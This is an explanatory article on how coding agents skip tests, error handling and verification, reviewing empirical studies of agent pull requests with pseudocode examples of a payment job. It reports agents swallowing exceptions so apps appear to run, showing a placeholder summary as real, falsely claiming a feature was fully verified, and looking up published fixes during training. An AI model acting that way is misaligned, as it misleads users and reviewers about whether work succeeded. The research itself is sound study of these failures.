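# Speed versus correctness in agentic coding: skipped tests, error handling and research, and how to measure the cost

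## What a coding agent leaves out when it stops at working code

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and decides when a task is done. A programmer gives it a request in ordinary language, such as "add discount codes to the checkout", and gets back changed code, often as a pull request (PR), which is a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into the codebase. The agent may need minutes for work that would take a person a day. The code may work in a demonstration but fail in use because a network call hangs, a customer types something unexpected or a server restarts at the wrong moment. Guarding against such events takes extra reading, code and tests, and an agent can skip much of that work without anyone noticing at first.

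### From request to pull request

On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions and limits. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two harnesses. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a task into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. The phases have no set length because the model chooses each step based on the last one, so it may read one file or thirty before its first edit.

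The model also determines when the task ends. In Codex, the harness sends the conversation so far to the model, which returns either a tool call or a message to the user (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message instead. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives much the same rule for ordinary turns in Claude Code, which end when the model judges the task complete or needs more information. Users can add an outside check, in which something other than the agent judges the work, but the basic loop does not require one.

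### Where an agent can save time

A coding agent can start leaving work out before it changes any code. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks, all real bugs from open-source Python projects. Agents that made their first edit later tended to solve more of the tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across agents), and so did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation (0.50). An agent built on Claude 3 Opus started editing at once, whatever the task, and solved 15.1%. However, another agent solved 78.5% while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation. I think the correlations are weak evidence of causation, because there are only 19 agents, the models are mostly old, and a stronger model may both read more and write better patches.

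The happy path is the course a program takes when every input is valid and every call succeeds. A failure path is the course it takes when an input is bad, a call fails or the process dies. Most programs have one or two happy paths and many failure paths, and a run in which nothing fails won't reveal that a failure path is missing.

A coding agent that stops at working code may also leave out tests, which are code that runs part of a program under chosen conditions and checks the outcome. The part of a test that determines whether the behaviour is right, usually an assertion, is called the test oracle. Tests remain useful after they are written because they catch regressions, where behaviour that worked before a change fails after it. An agent can check its code without saving the check as a test, and the two habits are easy to confuse. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*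 reports that Claude Code tried many cases on the command line, saved none of them unless told to, and often didn't rerun them after the next change. The report is one person's diary of one Python project, using late-2025 models.

Finally, an agent can save time by not running the tests or checking the result. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to re-verify a feature item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and the whole chain worked. The developer replied with an error showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed.

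How often an agent looks over its work depends heavily on the setup. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) classified the actions in 143,209 runs, including runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts or answers. The agent inspected the state of its files after its last edit in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at "xHigh" effort. Benchmark scores hide such differences. The paper also compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed measurably on at least two of six aspects of workflow, such as the number of test runs and the share of actions used to explore the code.

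Some agents keep working longer than they need to. In an experiment in *Done, But Still Working* (2026), researchers waited until an agent's patch first passed one of the agent's own tests, then asked the agent whether it would submit now. It chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases. In 61–72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests, which grade the agent's work and which the agent never sees. So agents don't always stop as soon as they can, at least for bug fixes of this kind.

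But an agent can do a lot of checking without checking a wide range of things. Benchmarks typically build their hidden tests from two sets, as *Switch-SWE* (2026) does. Tests in the first set fail before the fix and should pass after it. Tests in the second passed before the fix and should still pass, so they catch regressions. Neither set reveals missing failure handling unless someone wrote a test that triggers the failure. The agent's own tests have the same limit. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks with small, apparently easy fixes that none of the 19 agents solved. The best agents found the right file every time, and their patches passed the agents' own tests, but in ten of the 12 tasks they misjudged where in the program the fix belonged or how much it should cover.

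### An order, a card and a crash

An invented example makes the missing work concrete. A shop has a job that runs once for every order. The happy-path version fits in six lines:

```
function process(order):
    reserve_stock(order.items)
    charge = charge_card(order.customer, order.total)
    save_order(order, charge.id)
    send_receipt(order.customer)
    return "ok"
```

This code will work in a demonstration. But if a machine restart or a new deployment kills the process just after it charges the card, the customer has paid and the shop has no order. Running the job again from the start reserves the goods and charges the card a second time. The code lacks crash recovery, the ability to restart after being killed midway and reach a correct state.

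Suppose a program tries to charge a customer's card and the request times out, meaning that no answer arrives within the time the program is set to wait. The obvious response is to retry by sending the same request again. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* lists three things that may have happened: the connection never opened, the connection broke while the server was still working, or the server finished but its reply got lost. The program often cannot tell which. Retrying is right in the first case but charges the customer twice in the third. It would be safe in all three if the charge were idempotent, meaning that repeating it would not change the result. Setting an address to a given value is idempotent, but charging a card is not unless the payment company provides a way to make it so.

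The third fault looks like diligence. A program signals a failed call by raising an exception, and the surrounding code can catch it:

```
    try:
        charge = charge_card(order.customer, order.total)
        save_order(order, charge.id)
        send_receipt(order.customer)
    except Error as e:
        log(e)
    return "ok"
```

This version never crashes on a failed call. If the bank declines the card, the customer still sees "ok" and waits for a parcel that nobody will send, while the goods stay reserved. If the charge succeeds but the database then rejects the order, the customer has also paid for that parcel. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, had built more than 15 applications with five coding agents and similar tools as of November 2025, and found that the agents repeatedly suppressed errors so that the application would appear to run. In a journal app, when a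 request for a summary failed, the user kept seeing "Generating…" and the error appeared in a developer console. The group did not report how often agents did this or compare them with human programmers.

A repaired version needs three additions: an idempotency key, a limit on retries and a saved record of progress.

```
function process(order):
    job = find_or_create_job(order.id)     # saved row: step, key, age
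    if job.step == "new":
        transaction:
            reserve_stock(order.items)
            job.step = "reserved"
    if job.step == "reserved":
        if job.age > 24 hours: return "needs review"
        result = charge_with_retry(order, job.key)
        if result == UNKNOWN: return "pending"
        transaction:
            if result == DECLINED:
                release_stock(order.items)
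                job.step = "declined"
            else:
                save_order(order, result.id)
                queue_receipt(order.customer)
                job.step = "done"
    return job.step

function charge_with_retry(order, key):
    for attempt in 1 to 3:
        try:
            return charge_card(order.customer, order.total, key, timeout = 10s)
        except Timeout, ConnectionError, StillRunning:
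            wait 2^attempt seconds, plus a random extra
        except ServerError:
            return UNKNOWN
    return UNKNOWN
```

The idempotency key is a unique label for this one charge. The program saves it before the first attempt and sends the same key with every later one, so the payment company can recognise a repeat and return the first result without charging again. A transaction is a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail to. (The sketch assumes that stock, orders and job records share one database, and that only one worker at a time can hold a job.)

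After the crash, the saved row is still marked "reserved", so the next run skips reserving the stock, resends the charge with the old key, receives the result of the original charge and saves the order. Something has to start that next run. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres*, which works through a very similar job for an imaginary ride company, proposes a background process called a completer that looks for abandoned requests and finishes them. The article also moves the receipt email out of the main sequence, so the transaction only queues it and a separate worker sends it.

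The limits in the code come from how the payment service works. *Advanced error handling*, a guide for programmers from the payment company Stripe, says to treat the outcome of a request that returns a server error as unknown. Retrying with the same key only returns the same stored error, which is why the code uses "pending". Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old. Resending the request after that could charge the card a second time, so the guide says to stop retrying and find out what happened, and the code uses "needs review" for this case. The cap of three attempts also protects other systems. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, considers a chain of five services that each try three times. A struggling database at the bottom of the chain would receive 3^5 = 243 times its normal load.

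A test for the lost reply could be this short:

```
test "a lost reply does not charge the customer twice":
    bank = fake_bank(lose_first_reply = true)
    process(sample_order)
    assert bank.charge_count == 1
```

The last line is the oracle. The happy-path version with a bare retry around the charge would fail there because the count would be two. Without that line, the test would still run the same code and raise diff coverage (the share of a change's added executable lines that at least one test runs), but it would not detect a double charge.

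### How often "rarely" is

Suppose each of the four calls in the happy-path version fails 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. The rate is invented and serves only to show the arithmetic. An order then gets through all four with probability 0.995^4, and the share that meets at least one failure is

1 − 0.995^4 = 1.985%,

or 1,985 orders in 100,000. Ten trial orders, on the other hand, would all succeed with probability 0.995^40, about 82%. A programmer or an agent who tries the job ten times will therefore most likely see nothing wrong, and on a developer's machine, with a fake payment service that always answers, nothing will ever go wrong. Real failures also cluster, since one outage hits many orders at once, so the long-run average could hide months of calm and one very bad afternoon.

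The harm varies across the 1,985 orders. A missing receipt is a nuisance, while a second charge means a refund and an angry customer. Some failures stop the job with a visible error that someone can fix in a minute. A count of missing error handlers measures how often the agent omits them, but not how much damage the omissions do.

### Prototypes and production code

The six-line version is fine for a prototype, which is code written to try out or demonstrate an idea, with its author watching and no real money or customer data at stake. If it breaks, the author can run it again, so writing 28 lines instead of six would be a waste. Production code has to handle failures because other people depend on it and it runs with nobody watching. DAPLab's members make a similar distinction. They call this way of building software excellent for prototyping but say that features start to break beyond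 a simple demo.

Production code does not always need idempotency keys and recovery points either. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* recommends a single transaction for any job that uses only one database. The keys and recovery points become worthwhile only when a program changes something outside that database, whether in another company's system or in a separate service of its own. The need also depends on scale, since failures are occasional at thousands of calls a day and constant at millions, according to the article.

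Whether a shortcut is an error depends on how the code will be used, and users seldom say that in their request. "Write a job that charges the card and saves the order" could come from a student or from a shop with 100,000 customers, and even prototypes often end up in production.

The remaining empirical questions are how often agents omit this work in code that needs it, and whether they do so more often than human programmers. We also need to know how many failures reach users as a result, and how many hours someone later spends on repairs.

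## Tests in 4,882 pull requests written by agents

Anyone can download an open-source project, apply an agent's pull request and see which new lines the tests run. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examines 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests by five agents: Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. Of the 4,387 pull requests that changed code outside the test files, 49.6% also changed a test.

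Among the Java PRs without test changes, 37.6% had the label "docs", and a PR that mostly edits documentation may not need a test. This explanation is weaker for Python, where 40.5% of the PRs without test changes added features and 30.3% fixed bugs.

The PRs come from AIDev, a public dataset that many of the studies in this section use. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) reports that it contains more than 932,000 agent PRs from over 116,000 GitHub repositories. That paper and many others use a subset called AIDev-pop, which has 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars (a star is roughly a public bookmark). The agents in the subset were active between December 2024 and July 2025, and Codex wrote 65% of the PRs. Codex also wrote about 74% of the PRs in the sample that Dipongkor and colleagues started from, so their results mostly describe one product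 in mid-2025.

### Running the suite with and without the agent's tests

Either the project's existing tests or the agent's own tests may run an agent's new code. To separate the two, Dipongkor and colleagues ran each repository's whole test suite on the finished PR, then reversed only the changes to test files with `git apply -R` and ran the suite again. The second run shows how much of the agent's code the existing tests reach, and the difference between the runs shows how much the agent's tests add.

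For each run, they calculated diff coverage:

diff coverage = covered lines / (covered lines + missed lines)

Only executable lines that the PR adds outside the test files count. The researchers add up the lines from all files before dividing, so a long file weighs more than a short one. The gain from the agent's tests is then

gain = diff coverage with the agent's tests − diff coverage without them.

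Suppose a PR adds 40 executable lines. If the existing tests run 10 of them and the full suite runs 26, diff coverage rises from 25% to 65%, a gain of 40 percentage points. *Change And Cover* (2026) uses nearly the same ratio, called "patch coverage", to find the lines in a PR that still need a test.

The gain can also be negative, because reversing the agent's changes brings back any old tests the agent deleted or rewrote. In 36 Python PRs labelled as test work, average coverage was 2.2 points lower with the agent's changes than without them, though a difference that small could be chance.

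The researchers measured coverage only for merged PRs from repositories with at least ten agent PRs, which left 14 Java and 55 Python repositories. Running a test suite requires a working build, and they could build and measure only 10 of the Java repositories and 34 of the Python ones.

| | Java | Python |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged PRs with coverage results | 213 | 1,664 |
| Changed lines that existing tests run | 61.5% | 27.0% |
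| PRs that also change tests | 64 | 605 |
| Their average diff coverage without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their average diff coverage with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share of them in which the agent's tests raise coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| Try-catch lines that no test runs | 86.0% of 43 | 81.0% of 1,356 |

### Why so few of the agents' tests raised coverage

The 35.9% for Java understates how well the agents did because, according to the paper, existing tests already ran every changed line in 42.2% of PRs, so new tests could not raise coverage there. The 42.2% appears to refer to 27 of the 64 PRs with tests, since no whole number of the 41 PRs without a gain gives that percentage. If so, only 37 PRs had room to improve, and the agents' tests raised coverage in 23 of them, or 62%. For new features, the tests raised average coverage from 39.7% to 87.0%, although this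 is based on only 17 PRs.

The ceiling does not explain the Python results, because only 8% of the PRs had reached it. In 74.8% of the Python PRs without a gain, the agent had added tests that did not run the lines it had changed. Dipongkor and colleagues suggest that agents test happy paths without running large parts of their own changes.

The Python data from Dipongkor and colleagues suggest a more basic problem. The test suite probably never loaded the files that contain about half of the new code. Python executes a file's import lines and function definitions as soon as anything loads the file, but no test ran 58.4% of the import lines or 54.1% of the definitions that agents added. Agents may have written standalone scripts that no test touches, or the tests may have failed to start in the rebuilt repositories. Dipongkor and colleagues don't report how many tests failed to start, so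 it is hard to know how much of the Python result is due to neglect and how much to a broken setup.

### Error handling that no test runs

In the shop example, a try-catch block hid the declined card. A test reaches the block's error-handling code only by making a call fail, so low coverage is to be expected. In Java, tests missed 86.0% of the try-catch lines, while the paper's counts imply that they missed only about 28% of added lines overall.

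But the 86.0% figure represents 37 of only 43 lines. The 95% confidence interval would be about 73% to 93% if the lines were independent, and it is probably wider because lines from the same PR are not. The ten Java repositories are also small for the dataset, with a median of 29,000 lines of code compared with 102,000 across the dataset. The 43 lines probably don't include everything inside the blocks either, because the researchers labelled each line by the innermost construct around it. A method call inside a catch block would count as a method call.

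Python has 1,356 such lines, a large enough sample, but tests missed about 65% of all added Python lines, so 81.0% stands out much less. We can roughly correct for files that never loaded by assuming they hold 54.1% of the lines of every kind, the same as the figure for definitions. Under that assumption, tests missed about 20% of the assignments in the remaining files, close to the 16.1% in Java, and about 59% of the try-catch lines. The assumption is crude, but the gap between error handling and ordinary code is so wide that it probably exists in both languages.

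Diff coverage doesn't measure missing error handling, because code that was never written has no lines to count. An agent that writes no error handlers can therefore score higher than one that writes them but doesn't test them. Measuring what's missing requires other methods, such as reading the code or making its calls fail.

### More tests by the summer of 2025

Agents included tests more often over the months that AIDev covers. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of AIDev-pop PRs that added or modified at least one test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July.

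Part of the rise comes from a change in the dataset's mix of agents. Devin wrote all 412 PRs from January, while Codex wrote 69% of those from July. The share of Devin's PRs that include tests stayed near a third throughout. Codex's share rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, and Copilot's from 35% to 44%. Cursor's reached 29% in June and fell back to 23%. Because one product's share can change by 27 points in two months, any single figure for "agents" goes out of date quickly. We can't tell from the data whether OpenAI changed Codex or its users changed their requests.

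Tests made little difference to whether a PR got merged, with one exception:

| Agent | Merged, without / with tests | Median hours to close, without / with tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 70.6% / 72.1% | 1.03 / 4.15 |
| Codex | 86.2% / 85.2% | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| Copilot | 53.8% / 56.8% | 5.51 / 24.09 |
| Cursor | 75.6% / 71.6% | 0.56 / 7.04 |
| Devin | 60.6% / 44.1% | 3.43 / 38.72 |

For every agent except Codex, PRs with tests took at least four times as long to close as PRs without them. The PRs with tests were also much larger, so the extra time can't all be attributed to the tests. The median Claude Code PR changed 1,736 lines if it included tests and 183 if it did not. Half of Codex's PRs with tests closed in under a minute, so either the users had already looked at the work inside Codex or nobody read the tests.

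### Running a line without checking it

High diff coverage can coexist with tests that check almost nothing. Here is a function that takes a discount off a price but never lets the total fall below zero:

```
function order_total(price, discount):
    if discount > price: return 0
    return price - discount
```

And here is a three-line test for it:

```
test "applies a discount":
    total = order_total(100, 20)
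    assert total != null
```

The test runs both lines of the function, so diff coverage is 100%. But if the function added the discount to the price, the total would be 120 and the test would still pass, because the assertion only checks that the function returned a value. Changing the last line to `assert total == 80` would catch the mistake without changing the coverage.

Banik and colleagues looked for oracles in 86,156 test-file patches from AIDev-pop, where a patch is everything one PR did to one test file. They searched the added lines for the assertion commands of common testing frameworks and sorted the patches into eight categories. Five count as weak:

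- no assertion
- only a check that a value exists
- only a true-or-false check
- only a check that the code called a fake component
- only a comparison with a saved snapshot of earlier output

The three strong categories are a comparison with an expected value; a check on an error, a type or a member of a collection; and a combination of two or more strong checks. Patches that were weak or had no assertion made up 80.2% of the total.

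The four-in-five figure overstates how many agent-written tests check nothing. A patch contains only what changed, so if an agent renames a function inside an existing test, the patch has no assertion even though the test does. The "weak" label also covers some reasonable oracles, such as a check that an order is marked as paid. Newly created files avoid the first problem because the patch is the whole file. Among these, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code, so the agents differ too much to describe a typical one. The automatic labels matched human ones in 86.7% of a sample of 384 patches, which is accurate enough to detect differences this large.

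Reviewers may slightly favor stronger oracles. PRs that combined several strong checks merged less often than PRs with only weak ones (59.7% against 72.6%), but they were also larger and came from more popular projects. After adjusting for size, popularity, agent, language and type of task, Banik and colleagues found that the PRs with several strong checks had 1.28 times the odds of merging. Other differences, such as the experience of the person directing the agent, could still explain this result.

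### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether tests notice when the code is wrong. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as turning a minus into a plus, and reruns the tests. The altered program is called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. The tool then restores the code, makes a different change and repeats the process:

mutation score = mutants caught / mutants made

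Three mutants of the discount function are enough to separate the two versions of the test.

| Change to the function | `assert total != null` | `assert total == 80` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `price - discount` becomes `price + discount` | passes | fails |
| `discount > price` becomes `discount < price` | passes | fails |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | passes | passes |

The weak version catches none of the three mutants, and the exact version catches two. The third survives because neither version tests a discount larger than the price. Line coverage could not show this gap because the condition and `return 0` are on the same line, which ran. A test with a price of 10, a discount of 20 and an expected total of 0 would catch the third mutant.

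Mutation testing needs a test run for every mutant, and no test can detect some mutants because they behave the same as the original code. For example, if `discount > price` becomes `discount >= price`, the function still returns 0 when the two are equal. Like diff coverage, mutation testing cannot reveal a missing retry or error handler, because it only alters code that exists.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) applied mutation testing to much newer agents. The researchers gave 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, the 500 Python tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and kept the patches that solved their task. Of those patches, 81.5% edited a test file. The researchers then planted 1,962 mutants in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of the mutants, existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's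 own tests caught 77.1%.

These numbers are evidence against the idea that agents' tests are empty. The comparison with existing tests favors the agents, because nobody wrote those tests for the new code. The benchmark's tests are a tougher standard, and the agents' tests scored within nine points of them. They also caught 102 of the mutants that the benchmark's tests missed. However, the sample excludes every patch that failed, and an agent that misunderstood the task would probably have repeated the misunderstanding in its test. SWE-bench Verified also consists of well-known projects that already have good test suites, unlike many of the repositories in AIDev.

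Mutants can also serve as feedback for writing tests. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that updates a test and measures its mutation score. If the score is too low, the system turns the surviving mutants into instructions for stronger assertions.

### Do human programmers test more?

Dipongkor and colleagues had no human control group, so their figures can't show whether agents test less than people do. Human programmers also often leave tests out of bug fixes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Levin and Yehudai of 61 Java projects. In half of them, fewer than a quarter of the bug-fixing commits touched a test.

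*Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,122 human PRs from AIDev with 6,582 agent PRs. Tests appeared in 42.9% of the agent PRs and 40.0% of the human ones. However, this comparison mixes projects, so if people use agents mainly in projects with lax testing, agents will look worse than they are.

*Testing with Coding Agents* deals with that problem and uses more recent data. It covers 114,134 PRs that 391 Java repositories merged between January 2025 and April 2026, 18,375 of them with visible agent involvement. In the pooled data, agent and human PRs change tests almost equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). Among PRs of the same size within the same repository, agent PRs change tests more often (55.0% against 45.8% in a typical repository). The pooled figures don't show this difference because agent PRs come disproportionately from projects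 that test less.

Milanese and colleagues measured coverage in the 95 repositories whose test suites they could run. Among PRs that changed both code and tests, the suites ran 51.3% of the new lines in agent PRs and 48.1% in human PRs. The difference is not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with agent coverage anywhere from 3 points lower to 9 points higher. Human programmers, like agents, left about half of their new lines unrun, even in PRs where they had worked on the tests.

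Milanese and colleagues also found that 6.4% of newly added tests in agent PRs had no explicit oracle, compared with 10.6% in human PRs. Both shares are much lower than the one Banik and colleagues report, because Milanese and colleagues examined whole tests and counted any assertion as an oracle. The human figure may also be somewhat too high, since human programmers more often move their assertions into helper functions, which the count ignores. In nine TypeScript projects, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with AI Agents*, likewise found a median of two assertions per test for agents and one for humans. More assertions don't necessarily make a better test, and Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues name mutation testing as the next step.

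Some results favour human programmers. Their PRs modify and delete existing tests more often, whereas agents tend to add new ones. In test-only PRs, agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they touched, compared with 55.6% for human tests, although only 11 repositories had such PRs from both groups. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), another AIDev study, could not classify 11.58% of the assertions in agents' tests, compared with 1.46% in human tests, and it rated agents' tests as flakier (more likely to pass or fail at random). But agents scored higher on the variety of edge cases, which matters more for failure paths, with 0.62 compared with 0.32 for humans.

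These comparisons do not fully separate agent work from human work. The agent PRs in *Testing with Coding Agents* include whatever the developers asked for, rewrote or added themselves, and some "human" PRs surely contain agent work that left no trace. All the PRs were merged, so the worst work on both sides is missing. The repositories are also small, with a median of three stars. Still, this is the best human baseline available, and it does not support the claim that agents skip tests more often than people do. There is no comparable baseline for error handling, because Milanese and colleagues did not break down coverage by type of code.

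Defects are a more direct measure of harm than tests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent PRs with 2,275 merged human PRs from popular Python projects. The agent PRs introduced bugs about as often as the human PRs or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Data collection ended in November 2025, when most of the agents had been available for less than a year, so bugs that take longer to surface would not appear in either group.

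## Error handling, retries and crash recovery in agent-written code

Bad error handling takes two forms that are easy to confuse. In the first, missing handling, the program has no code to deal with a failed call, so the exception usually stops it with an error message. In the second, a hidden failure, the program catches the exception and continues as if the call had worked. For example, an order job might return "ok" after the bank declines the card.

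A tool that looks only for swallowed exceptions (exceptions that the code catches and then drops) will find nothing wrong with a file that has no error handling. If a user then asks an agent to stop that file from crashing, the agent can wrap the failing call in a try block that ignores the error, which hides the failure.

Missing error handling tends to be noticed sooner than suppressed errors, because someone sees the crash. In one of DAPLab's examples, an agent built a journal app and used a placeholder instead of the key to an outside service. When the user asked for a summary of an entry, the call failed and the app displayed a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day…", with no sign that the summary was fake. DAPLab points out that suppressed errors also hide problems from the agent, which relies on error messages to decide what to fix next.

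Hidden failures can also disable the checks that should reveal other failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an audit program in the software that runs a language-model agent. The program counted only checks with the status "fail", so it missed checks that had crashed, which had the status "error", and reported no problems. In a related fault, 67 checks passed for months while running an empty piece of code. The example shows that a hidden failure can last for months, but not how often agents write one.

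### A scan of 955 agent files and 955 human files

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of hidden failures in agent and human code. Its scanner, also called AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit), parses source files without running them and looks for patterns that may conceal a failure. Thirteen of its 15 checks are automatic.

Parris matched 955 agent-attributed files from AIDev with 955 human files by language and size. A scanner reported 415 high-severity findings in the agent files (0.435 per file) and 231 in the human files (0.242 per file). The agent files had more such findings per file in JavaScript (0.682 against 0.367), Python (0.293 against 0.129) and TypeScript (0.319 against 0.224).

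He also published counts for six individual checks. They appear to be numbers of files with at least one finding.

| Pattern | Agent files | Human files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swallowed or neutralised exception | 263 | 185 |
| Safeguard relaxed outside production | 23 | 13 |
| Background task without supervision | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded output presented without a warning | 43 | 45 |
| Fallback behaviour scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
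| Empty result that could mean "absent" or "failed" | 30 | 32 |
| Success returned after a critical failure | not reported | not reported |
| Retried write without idempotency control | not reported | not reported |

The last two rows are the checks closest to the false "ok" and the double charge, so the study does not show whether agents make those mistakes more often. The evidence for a difference comes mainly from swallowed exceptions. If the counts are files, 27.5% of the agent files and 19.4% of the human files had at least one swallowed exception, a gap of about 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4 to 12 points if the files were independent.

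The files in Parris's main study aren't independent, because files from one repository tend to share habits. The agent files come from only 135 repositories, an average of seven each, while the human files come from 279, with a limit of four each. An earlier pilot with 300 files on each side shows how much the choice of files can matter. A single file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human TypeScript, and the Python results were almost equal for agents and humans (0.11 and 0.12). The pilot found 0.267 high-severity findings per agent file. The agents' rate was 63% higher in the main study, although both samples of agent files came from AIDev. That difference is not far below the 80% gap between agents and humans in the main study.

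Another problem is that the human files in the main study may include some agent work. For the pilot, Parris used repositories whose latest commit was older than January 2022, which makes agent work very unlikely. For the main study, he built a new pool of files from GitHub pull requests and filtered out those with signs of AI involvement, but he gives no cut-off date. Any agent work left in the pool would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

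Differences between the projects could instead inflate the count of swallowed exceptions in agent files. Parris did not match files by domain or framework. If people use agents more for web applications that call many outside services, agent files will contain more try blocks, and so more places where the scanner could find a swallowed exception. Dividing the number of swallowed exceptions by the number of exception handlers would show whether agents write worse handlers or just more of them.

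Parris also acknowledges that some of the patterns the scanner flags are intentional rather than bugs. For example, a developer may want a web page to ignore a failed call to its visitor counter. He reports no test of the scanner against human judgement. He did have a language model review three files from his own development environment, where the scanner had reported 22 failed checks, and the model agreed with only five. Parris takes the other 17 as signs that language models also suppress failures when they review code. They could equally be false alarms from the scanner, and a human would have to check each one to find out.

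Parris wrote the study alone and designed the scanner after noticing the pattern in his own AI-assisted projects. I consider the result moderate evidence that agent files from mid-2025 contained more swallowed exceptions than human files of similar size, but weak evidence of how many more.

### CodeRabbit's comparison of 470 pull requests

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 open-source PRs co-written by AI with 150 apparently written by humans alone. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group. Most of CodeRabbit's examples are cases where handling is missing, such as omitted null checks, guardrails and early returns, so the comparison includes some of what AIRA does not cover.

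However, the AI-assisted PRs had more issues of almost every kind. They averaged 10.83 issues each, compared with 6.45 for the human PRs, a ratio of 1.68. The error-handling ratio was only slightly higher, at nearly two, and readability problems were more than three times as common. These figures are not evidence that error handling is a special weakness of AI-written code.

CodeRabbit counts issues per PR, which penalises whichever group writes longer PRs. The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. An older study from the code-analysis company Sonar, *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025), scanned Java solutions from five models. Claude Sonnet 4 had the most issues per passing task (2.11) and OpenCoder-8B the fewest (1.45). Per thousand lines of code, the two swapped places, with 19.48 issues for Claude and 32.45 for OpenCoder-8B,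 because Claude wrote about three times as much code.

CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool and recommends it on the same page as its findings, so it has an interest in finding problems. It acknowledges that it could not confirm who wrote each PR and assumed that people wrote the PRs without signs of AI. CodeRabbit's and Parris's findings point in the same direction, which is more believable because their errors probably differ. Neither tested the code by running it and making a call fail.

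### Does training reward code that hides its failures?

Parris calls his explanation the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. Developers train language models partly on feedback about their output, and people who rate a program mark it down more heavily for crashing than for returning something slightly wrong. Over many rounds of training, the model may learn to write code that avoids visible crashes even when the program should crash. Before Parris, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) made a similar complaint on X, writing that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions". He suggested that the cause was reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its output.

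Simple arithmetic shows when training would create such a pressure. Let p be the probability that an exception occurs while someone or something grades the program. Then

average gain from hiding = p × (score for a hidden failure − score for a visible failure).

Suppose p, the chance that a program hits an exception, is 10%, and a rater gives 0.3 to a program that hides the failure and 0 to one that crashes. Hiding failures then gains 0.03 points per program on average. If an automatic grader gives 0 to both, hiding gains nothing. If a test forces the call to fail, p rises to 1, and if that test gives 1 for a clear error and 0 for a false success, hiding the failure loses a full point. Network calls in a training sandbox may rarely fail, but p also includes exceptions caused by the model's own bugs, which could be much more common.

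The incentive therefore depends on how the grader scores failures, and training methods do this differently. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) points out that an all-or-nothing test gives a wrong output the same zero as a syntax error. It proposes partial credit instead, some of it for running without a crash. That makes learning easier, but it also creates the incentive that worries Parris. Developers already know that training can reinforce behaviour that raises the score without improving the work. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that looked up the published fix for a bug they were supposed to repair.

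None of this shows that such a reward caused the swallowed exceptions in real code. DAPLab's and Parris's observations fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit a model that had copied bad habits from its training data. Human programmers swallow exceptions too, apparently in nearly a fifth of the human files in Parris's study. Parris derived all his checks from the hypothesis, yet agents did clearly worse on only two of the six for which he gives counts. The missing null checks that CodeRabbit found are some evidence against the hypothesis, since a model trained to avoid crashes should tend to add them.

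Inability is a poor explanation for missing error handling, at least in simple cases. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, removed the exception code from 304 Java methods and gave models each stripped method along with tests for the exceptional case. GPT-5 Mini passed the tests on its first attempt about 83% of the time, and 95% with extra information about the surrounding code. The models may have seen the original projects in training, and the tests specified exactly which error to raise. Still, the models could usually write the code once they were shown that it was needed.

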